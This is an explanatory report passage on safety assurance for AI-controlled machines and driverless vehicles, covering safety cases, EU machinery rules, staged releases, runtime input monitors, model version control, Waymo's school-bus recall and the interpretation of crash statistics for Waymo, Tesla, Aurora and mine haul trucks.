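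UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers a whole autonomous product, such as a driverless car. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise collision, was one of its main writers. A company has to write a safety case and work through a long list of things that engineers tend to overlook, such as poor maintenance or unusual road users. The standard sets no minimum number of test miles and no pass mark, so two assessors could accept different levels of risk. It requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show that a claim in the safety case is no longer true. For the packing arm, one indicator could be whether it takes longer than 0.4 seconds to stop in a weekly test.

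For AI in road vehicles generally, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* also covers the evidence that a safety argument needs.

### Independent challenge

The people who write a safety case usually want the machine approved. Leveson, one of the developers of STPA, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather they look for ways it could be unsafe.

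A safety case prepared uncritically can miss serious dangers. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

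The usual remedy is to have somebody independent challenge the argument. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that the company had approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. So besides independence, a reviewer needs time, access to the original test results, the authority to delay the release, and a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict.

At the packing cell, a good reviewer would challenge the assumptions, for example by crawling towards the arm or leaning over a stack of boxes. Somebody running at 3 metres per second would need a distance of 1.75 metres, so the reviewer might reject the third claim unless the plant can stop people from running there. The plant should record each objection and its answer, because later changes to the cell may invalidate the answer.

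### EU law for machines with AI

In the European Union, a machine maker also has to comply with the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Makers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent assessment body has to examine any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. If the maker builds a system of this kind into a machine, the body has to examine only that system.

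The packing arm's AI would not need this assessment, because a conventional scanner performs the safety function. A network that detects people and stops the arm might need it. The regulation clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers one that the maker trains and then freezes, because it doesn't define "self-evolving". A maker who assumes a frozen network is exempt saves the cost of an assessment, but may have to withdraw the machine if the authorities disagree.

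The regulation also forbids a self-evolving control system from taking the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and requires that people be able to correct the machine at any time. Software that performs a safety function must keep data on its safety-related decisions for a year. The machine must also keep a log of new safety software versions for five years after each upload, which would help investigators find out which model was running when an accident happened.

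The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of duties for AI safety components in machinery. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this. EUROGIP explains that it moved machinery to another section of the Act's annex, so the Act's technical requirements no longer apply to machinery directly. The Omnibus entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

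Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must restore those requirements by writing them into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which should apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements include duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until then, makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. Taylor Wessing (2026) warned before the law was adopted that makers would still have to carry out a risk assessment, even with no harmonised standard to follow.

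The European Trade Union Confederation objects to this gap in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, published in Social Europe. It imagines a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The forklift keeps no record that could show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The confederation argues that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but can't create one, and that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent duties for AI. The second claim goes a little too far, since the regulation already requires decision records and an outside assessment of self-evolving safety components. But it has nothing comparable on training data, and nobody yet knows how much of the AI Act the delegated acts will carry over.

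*What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) gives the same date for AI in other regulated products as for machinery, 2 August 2028. The European Parliament had wanted to remove all of those products from the Act, and the dispute nearly ended the negotiations.

The deal also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), AI that only assists users or improves performance won't automatically face the high-risk duties if its failure creates no health or safety risk. The forklift's emergency braking should still count as a safety component, even if the maker argues that the driver is responsible for braking and the AI only assists, because a failure could kill somebody.

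### Unfinished standards and driverless permits

Assessors still have no finished international standard for AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC TS 22440 should provide one, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI says it will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around an AI system, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. Belliardi listed all three parts as in progress in May 2026. The latest stage ISO/IEC records for Part 3 is the close of voting on a committee draft, on 11 April 2026. A committee draft still needs revision and another vote, so a supplier can't yet claim that its product complies with the finished specification. Belliardi points out that AI in manufacturing must meanwhile meet the existing safety and security standards.

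The US government doesn't approve cars, driverless or not, before they go on sale. The maker certifies that a car meets the federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. States decide who may run driverless cars on their roads. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers there also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

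A California permit for self-driving cars covers stated operating conditions, and the company needs approval before widening them. The state can also suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise's. A company can generally update the software without a new permit if the cars stay within the approved conditions, so the state has more control over where the cars drive than over each version of their software.

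### A staged release

A plant can also release an AI in stages, even when no law requires it. The table gives a possible plan for the packing arm, assuming the arm makes 500 movements in an eight-hour shift. Here the safety envelope means the scanner plus separate limits on speed and position.

| Stage | Entry condition | Exposure limit | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | The reviewer has accepted the safety case | The AI's proposals are only recorded | Any proposed movement that breaks a limit and that nobody can explain |
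| Supervised control | 3,000 proposals in a row within the limits | One shift a day at half speed, with an operator watching from outside the arm's reach | Three interventions by the envelope in one shift |
| One cell | 20 supervised shifts without a stop | Full speed in one cell, with an approved list of boxes | The same, or any failed test of the envelope |
| Wider use | Three months in one cell without a stop | Two more cells a month, all with the same software | The same in any cell, and all cells stop if the cause could affect them |

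Any injury, or any contact that the safety case ruled out, should stop the release at every stage.

The plant should check that a stop rule is neither too sensitive nor too slow. Suppose the rule stops the arm after three interventions by the envelope in one shift, and the envelope normally intervenes once in 2,000 movements, or 0.25 times a shift. A normal arm would then have about a 0.2% chance of triggering the rule in any one shift, and about a 4% chance over a 20-shift trial. If a fault made interventions ten times as common, the chance would rise to 46% per shift, and the rule would stop the arm after about two shifts on average. A rule that stopped the arm after a single intervention would react faster to the fault, but it would also stop a normal arm in about one shift out of five.

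The plant should set these numbers before the release starts, because managers who have already promised a customer more output may be tempted to dismiss three interventions as bad luck and wait for a fourth. The rule should also name the person who can restart the arm.

Limiting exposure also limits how often a hidden fault can do damage before anyone finds it. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 movements would occur about once a week in one cell running three shifts a day, and seven or eight times a day across 50 cells. The plant would find the fault sooner with 50 cells, but many more people could be near an arm when it happened.

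### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

The cell will change after its release. A runtime monitor is software that checks during operation whether a model's inputs, outputs or assumptions are still valid. Many monitors score each image on how unfamiliar it looks and reject those that score above a threshold. The machine can then slow down, stop or signal for help.

Suppose a warehouse vehicle's camera checks 10,000 scenes in an eight-hour shift, and 100 of them are unfamiliar enough to mislead the model. Each alarm stops the vehicle for 30 seconds. The table compares three alarm thresholds.

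| Threshold | Unfamiliar scenes caught | Unfamiliar scenes missed | False alarms | Time lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 990 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 198 | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| High | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 minutes |

The low threshold misses the fewest unfamiliar scenes, but handling its false alarms would take longer than the whole shift. At the high threshold, the vehicle hardly stops, but the monitor misses half of the unfamiliar scenes. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. To reduce both, the plant needs a better monitor or fewer unfamiliar scenes, for example through better lighting.

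In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, outlined it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. By this strict measure, it was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

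The team then added three monitors, each looking for a different kind of problem:

- A position monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range set for a normal landing.
- An appearance monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training images.
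- An internal monitor compared the network's internal values with those it had produced for correct detections during training, and rejected an image if they fell outside the usual ranges.

The first four columns below come from the study. The last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
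| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, close to the sum of what each caught alone. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other. But the monitors also rejected images that the network had got right, and these rejections amounted to 31.1% of all images. The team concludes that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

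The last column is less encouraging than the number of errors caught. Together, the monitors rejected about 41% of the images, yet 17.7% of the images they accepted were still wrong. They caught errors in 9.7% of the images, while rejecting 41% at random would have caught errors in about 8.2%. The internal monitor was the most selective, catching almost twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

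In a second experiment, the team altered the images with fog, blur, noise and extra brightness. Under the strongest brightness change, the appearance monitor rejected every image, so it missed no errors but also rejected the 39.5% of images that the network had got right. That may be acceptable for a rare fault, such as a broken camera. Under a medium level of frosted blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the images and the monitor caught errors in only 6%. It rejected about as many images as it had before the blur, which suggests that frosted blur hardly affects the four properties it measures.

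The images were synthetic, and the team judged each one separately. A real landing produces a stream of images, so losing one needn't mean abandoning the landing, though neighbouring images will often contain the same error. It is safer for a plant to reuse the study's method than to rely on its numbers. The plant should test its own monitor with the disturbances that its hazard analysis predicts, and count how many correct inputs the monitor rejects as well as how many errors it catches.

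A monitor that checks single images can also miss a gradual decline. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 studies and articles on monitoring models in use and explain that the right answers are often unavailable during operation, so engineers look for changes in the inputs or in the pattern of the model's answers. If an inspection camera that normally rejects 2% of parts starts to reject 6%, either the parts or the model may have got worse, and somebody has to examine a sample by hand to find out which.

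### Retraining, version locks and rollback

If the model has got worse, the usual response is to retrain it with new examples. Retraining can create new mistakes as well as correct old ones, so the earlier test results may no longer apply.

A new model can have a better average score than the old one and still make mistakes that the old one didn't. Suppose the old model got 100 of 10,000 saved images wrong and the new one gets 80 wrong. The new model may have corrected 60 of the old errors and added 40 others. If ten of those 40 images show people kneeling, the new model could be more dangerous despite its better score.

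The plant needs a regression test, which runs each new version on saved cases to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. The cases should include every past incident and every hazard in the safety case, and the plant should reject a model that fails any critical case, however high its average score. It should also keep some cases secret from the developers, because a model trained on all the saved cases could pass without having improved. Even a perfect result shows only that the known problems haven't come back.

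A version lock stops anyone from changing the model without going through these checks. The plant approves one copy and records its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. If any parameter changes, the code will almost certainly change too, and the machine loads only a file whose fingerprint matches. The lock should also cover camera settings, alarm thresholds and the software that prepares the images, since a new camera setting can change the model's output as much as retraining can.

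The supplier should agree to this before the sale, especially if it normally updates its products over the internet. If a plant in the EU changes the model in a way the maker didn't plan, and the change increases the risk enough to need new protective measures, the plant may take on the maker's legal duties.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a staged process for updating a simulated robot's skills. Each new version first had to pass four checks: whether the rest of the system could still use it, whether the existing safety rules still covered it, whether its behaviour had become worse, and whether the robot could still recover from a failure. Before taking over, it also had to run in an isolated test and then alongside the old version without controlling the robot. After the switch, the system kept monitoring the new version so that it could restore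 the old one.

They compared this with installing every new version immediately, over six rounds of updates that they repeated 15 times.

| Result | Immediate installation | Staged process |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations in the last round | 60% | 0 |

The staged process had no unsafe activations in any round, but it completed about five and a half percentage points fewer tasks. If each round had one update, there were 90 updates, so the true rate of unsafe activation could still be about 3%. Qin and colleagues also found that running a new version alongside the old one revealed faults that the isolated test had missed. Plants that skip this stage to save time could let such faults into production.

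Rollback, or returning to the previous version, succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where a new version's behaviour drifted after it took over. A plant therefore can't rely on rollback to protect people, and needs the safety envelope to keep working throughout. The plant should also practise rollback before it needs it. The old model may no longer fit if the plant has since replaced a camera or introduced a new product. The switch also has to wait until the machine reaches a safe exit state, because changing models while the arm is holding a box could leave the controller taking over with no record of what is in the gripper.

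### Waymo's school-bus recall

A company with a fleet of driverless cars can fix a fault in all of them within days, without bringing them into a garage. It can spread a new fault just as quickly, or wrongly believe it has fixed one.

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped near one of these buses and then drove around its front while children were getting off. In Austin, Texas, the school district used cameras on its buses to count 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between August and early December. Five of them happened in November, after Waymo had told the district it had updated the software.

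In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, but the cars stayed on the road. Waymo reported that all of them had already received the corrected software by 17 November, and that it knew of no injuries from the problem.

The illegal passes continued, and the district had counted more than 20 by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. That month in Austin, a car relied on wrong information from a remote agent and made the illegal pass that Senator Markey's office cited. A software test that assumed correct answers from the agents would have missed this problem, so an update like this one needs a test of the car and its remote agents together.

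Returning to the older software couldn't have solved the problem, because it also passed school buses. A company in this position can restrict where and when its cars drive until it has evidence that the correction works. The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo kept operating.

Collecting evidence from ordinary driving would also have taken a long time. Nineteen illegal passes in about 15 weeks is roughly 1.3 a week. To show with 95% confidence that an update had cut this rate by nine-tenths, Waymo would have needed about 24 school weeks in Austin without an illegal pass, assuming that its cars met buses as often as before. Tests with real buses on a closed site could have produced hundreds of encounters in a few days, though engineers would have had to vary the positions of the bus, the children and the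 other traffic to make those encounters informative.

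## Reading the safety record of driverless vehicles

Waymo's illegal passes of school buses in Austin caused no known injuries, so they did not raise its injury rate. A crash rate, the number of crashes divided by the distance driven, measures only part of safety. It can mislead even about that part, because companies and police count crashes differently and human drivers crash far more often in some places than in others.

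### Counting crashes and miles

US companies have to report their driverless cars' crashes to NHTSA. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 reported Waymo crashes in six months, but many of these crashes are very slight. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

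Human drivers rarely report contact that light, and they don't report many worse crashes either. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), cites an estimate that drivers didn't report over half of US crashes in 2019 to the police, including about a third of those with injuries. Comparing every reported Waymo crash with police records of human drivers' crashes would therefore make Waymo look much worse than it is.

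Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact. NHTSA then raised the threshold closer to the one for police reports, so a drop in reports after that date doesn't show that the cars became safer.

Another common mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of 2.1 crashes per million miles. A fleet with 3 crashed vehicles per million miles would look 43% worse than that baseline, although its rate is slightly better than the 3.3 for average drivers.

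### Waymo's record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, caused a serious injury or set off an airbag. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

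The company has since published data up to June 2026, using the same method. They cover 271.3 million miles on surface streets, excluding freeways, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
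|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injury, with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| An injury, with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| An injury, with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64% to 92% |

These counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, 88 of 183, are front-to-rear collisions, where the reduction is only 48%. A likely explanation is that, in Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the 40% reduction could be due to chance.

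The IIHS study is the best outside check on Waymo's claims. Its researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. In about 50 million miles, Waymo cars with no human driver had 64 crashes that met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024 was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

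Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and no journal had yet reviewed the preprint. But a few wrong judgments wouldn't change the conclusion. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude some 139 of the 308 driverless incidents they left out. A more serious limitation is that Waymo supplied the mileage data.

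### Empty cars and new software

Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars, so there were fewer people to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. The empty cars explain part of the drop in injuries, but probably not most of it, because crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

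A harsher test counts only the miles with a passenger. If half of Waymo's miles were empty everywhere, its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.34 per million passenger-carrying miles, still 64% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Empty miles also add traffic, but Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before the number of injury crashes rose.

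Waymo's figures combine every version of its software, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes for each. The combined figures are therefore slow to show that safety has worsened. If the cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over the first 220 million miles, and a bad update then doubled the rate for the last 51 million, the combined rate would rise only to about 0.80, and the headline reduction would fall from 82% to 79%. The figures also appear months later, while an update can arrive overnight. A regulator that wants to catch a bad update needs the miles and crashes for each version.

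### Which human drivers to compare with

The choice of benchmark affects the result more than anything else. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for human drivers in the San Francisco urban area. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injuries, which would raise 1.27 to about 1.87. It also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. This is reasonable because crashes are more common there, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen.

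Waymo's rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90% below the company's own benchmark, 64% below the adjusted IIHS figure and 47% below the unadjusted one. The two sources define their areas and crashes differently, so the last two percentages are rough. A reader who sees only the 90% figure can't tell how much it depends on the choice of benchmark.

IIHS found that Waymo's rate for crashes of all severities was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the gap. The study's figures support this. Injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in San Francisco and 29% in Phoenix, as would happen if many minor crashes in San Francisco went unrecorded.

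Some critics object that the human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show that modern automatic braking works. A study of insurance claims, conducted by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, answers much of the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers generally, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models with driver assistance.

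There is no equally good answer to the objection that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on today's roads, which include such drivers, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. That is a fair defence of the benchmark, but as Teoh and colleagues point out, beating the average driver doesn't make a car "safe", and a careful driver who switches to a robotaxi will gain less than 82%.

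Koopman, who analysed the Cruise collision, also argues that company dashboards can work as public relations and play down unusual cases and traffic jams, according to Infobae. A crash rate leaves out events such as the school-bus passes. Waymo's crash rate also didn't show the problem that led it to stop using freeways in May 2026 while it improved how its cars handle construction sites. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a local news article, reports that federal data showed no Waymo incidents at freeway construction sites in Phoenix.

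### What the miles show about deaths

Suppose human driving leads to 1 death per 100 million miles, and a driverless fleet has covered 100 million miles with none. By the rule of three, the fleet's true rate could be as high as 3 per 100 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a death. The fleet has therefore not been shown to have a lower death rate than human drivers.

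The fleet would need 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers, and 600 million to show that it has at most half their death rate. The company also has to fix the distance in advance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that extending the test after a death would raise the chance of wrongly passing the fleet above the intended 5%.

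Waymo's figures count every fatal crash involving one of its cars, so the human rate to compare them with is higher than 1 per 100 million miles. Teoh and colleagues counted human drivers' crashes in the same way and found 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but at the human rate there would be a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

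At the human rate, 271 million miles would lead to about six involvements in fatal crashes. Waymo lists three crashes with a serious injury or a death, and doesn't say how many were fatal. If one was, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, below the human rate of 2.2, but if two were, the limit is 2.3, slightly above the human rate. The comparison is rough because the human figure covers earlier years and leaves out Atlanta, but it shows that a single crash can still change the result. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to report on deaths separately.

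Federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death in a Waymo crash. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. A count of fatal crashes includes this one even though the Waymo car was struck from behind.

Waymo's researchers also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, with their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, especially since driverless cars don't speed or drive drunk. But the study covers only crashes that human drivers had, and a driverless car can make mistakes that people rarely make, as when the Cruise car drove on with a woman underneath.

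### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car, and began offering some rides there without one in January 2026. A fair crash rate would need separate mileage for rides with and without the employee. No national rule requires companies to publish mileage, and Teoh and colleagues say that companies other than Waymo release very little or none. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) also finds no common measure for comparing companies' safety claims.

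Tesla has to report crashes, but a crash count without the miles driven can't show whether its cars are safer than Waymo's or than human drivers. Companies can also black out parts of their crash descriptions. Nearly all the descriptions the IIHS team read had something missing, and a few were blank.

Even good mileage data reveal little about the safety of the software alone if a supervisor was aboard. If supervisors prevent nine out of ten crashes, software with a recorded rate of 1 crash per million miles would have had 10 per million without them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that test cars with a safety driver in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers did, but that result reflects the combined performance of the software and the safety driver.

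*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does without mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes, the software probably handles intersections relatively well. But a fleet that crashed ten times as often in every situation would have the same mix, so this method can reveal a weakness but can't show whether Tesla or Waymo is safer.

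### Driverless freight trucks

Aurora, an American company, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. In early 2026 it added a 1,000-mile route from Fort Worth to Phoenix, which takes about 15 hours; a human driver would need about twice as long because of compulsory rest. Jacobs reports in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that Aurora then had 30 trucks, 10 of them fully driverless, and expected more than 200 by the end of the year. Aurora has since announced that a customer, Value Truck, will use its second-generation trucks on the Phoenix route and between Dallas and Laredo. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo and its partners had also launched a service in Texas.

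By early 2026, Aurora had logged more than 250,000 driverless miles and claimed a perfect safety record. The distance driven with nobody aboard was probably shorter, because truck makers such as Paccar required an observer in the cab and many trucks still carried one.

The record is also far too short to prove much. With no crashes in 250,000 miles, the upper limit on the crash rate is 12 per million miles. An average human driver on the city streets in the IIHS study would have a 36% chance of covering that distance without a recorded crash. To show a death rate no higher than 1 per 100 million miles, the fleet would need to drive about 1,200 times as far without a death. That would take 200 trucks, each driving 1,000 miles a day, about four years.

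Weather affects where Aurora's driverless trucks can go and how to interpret their safety record. Aurora started with daytime driving, then added nights and the route west to El Paso. It says its latest software can handle the climates of the American South and Southwest. A customer would want figures that are easier to check, such as the heaviest rain and strongest wind in which a truck may drive, and how many hours the trucks spent parked because of rain or wind.

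Parking driverless trucks in bad weather is sensible, but it can make their driving look safer than it is. Suppose 10% of human truck miles and 20% of human truck crashes happen in bad weather. The human crash rate in good weather is then 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 89%, of the overall human rate. A driverless fleet that drove only in good weather, and only as well as people do, would look 11% safer when compared with the overall human rate.

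### Why a city record doesn't transfer to trucks

Waymo's 271 million miles can't make up for Aurora's short record, even though both companies' vehicles use AI to drive on public roads. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's data come only from urban roads that it had mapped in advance. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the crashes involving human drivers.

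A two-tonne car at 40 km/h has about 120,000 joules of kinetic energy. The 36-tonne truck described earlier has about 90 times as much at 90 km/h. The car stops in about 14 metres if it takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, while the truck needs 75 metres. The truck's sensors therefore have to recognise a stopped vehicle or a piece of debris from over five times as far away, and an error that would cause only minor damage in the city could kill several people on a freeway.

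Trucks on freeways also face different kinds of crash. Waymo reduced injury crashes most at intersections, where it had 15 instead of an expected 404, but a truck on a freeway rarely crosses an intersection. It has to follow other traffic, change lanes and notice queues ahead. Waymo's smallest reduction was in front-to-rear crashes. Other drivers' mistakes caused many of those crashes, but they would be just as hard for a truck to prevent.

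Stopping in its lane is also more dangerous for a truck on a freeway than for a robotaxi on a city street. Waymo's record is good evidence that a company can make a driverless vehicle safer than the average driver in one kind of place. A trucking company still has to collect evidence with its own trucks, loads and roads.

### Haul trucks in mines

Mining companies have run driverless haul trucks, mainly in the iron mines of Western Australia, for longer than anyone has run a robotaxi service. These machines are more dangerous than a freight truck because a loaded one can weigh 400 tonnes and at 40 km/h has about 25 million joules of kinetic energy, more than twice as much as the freight truck. The mines keep them safe largely by controlling who else is on the road.

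A typical mine sets aside an area for the driverless trucks and lets in only trained people whose vehicles broadcast their position. A central system assigns each truck a route and slows or stops it if another vehicle comes too close. The trucks also carry sensors to detect obstacles, but because children are kept out of the area, they don't have to recognise hazards such as a child chasing a ball.

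Staffed vehicles still have to work in the areas where mines run driverless trucks, and they are the main danger. In August 2014, a driverless truck at a mine in Western Australia turned across the path of a staffed water cart at an intersection. The cart's driver didn't know where the truck was about to go, and the two vehicles were too close to avoid a collision. The driver wasn't badly hurt. Both vehicles were allowed in the area, so the access rules couldn't prevent the collision. A display of each truck's planned route helps only if drivers look at it and its map is up to date.

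Two driverless trucks also collided at a mine in the state in 2019, after heavy rain. Nobody was in either truck, so the collision damaged the trucks but hurt no one.

Single incidents like these can't establish a collision rate. A regulator would also need to know how many hours the trucks worked and how often they came near staffed vehicles. The second number matters because controlled access reduces it. Suppose a truck passes close to a staffed vehicle 40 times a shift, with three shifts a day, and 1 in 100,000 of these passes ends in a collision. A mine with 50 such trucks would have about 22 collisions a year. If separate roads and better scheduling cut the passes to four a shift, the mine would have about two collisions a year, with no improvement in the AI.

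A freight company can't do the same on a public freeway, because it doesn't control who else drives there. It could get part of the benefit on a private road between a port and a warehouse. But if a contractor, or anyone who finds the gate open, drives in without a transmitter, the central system can't track that vehicle, and only the truck's own sensors can prevent a collision.
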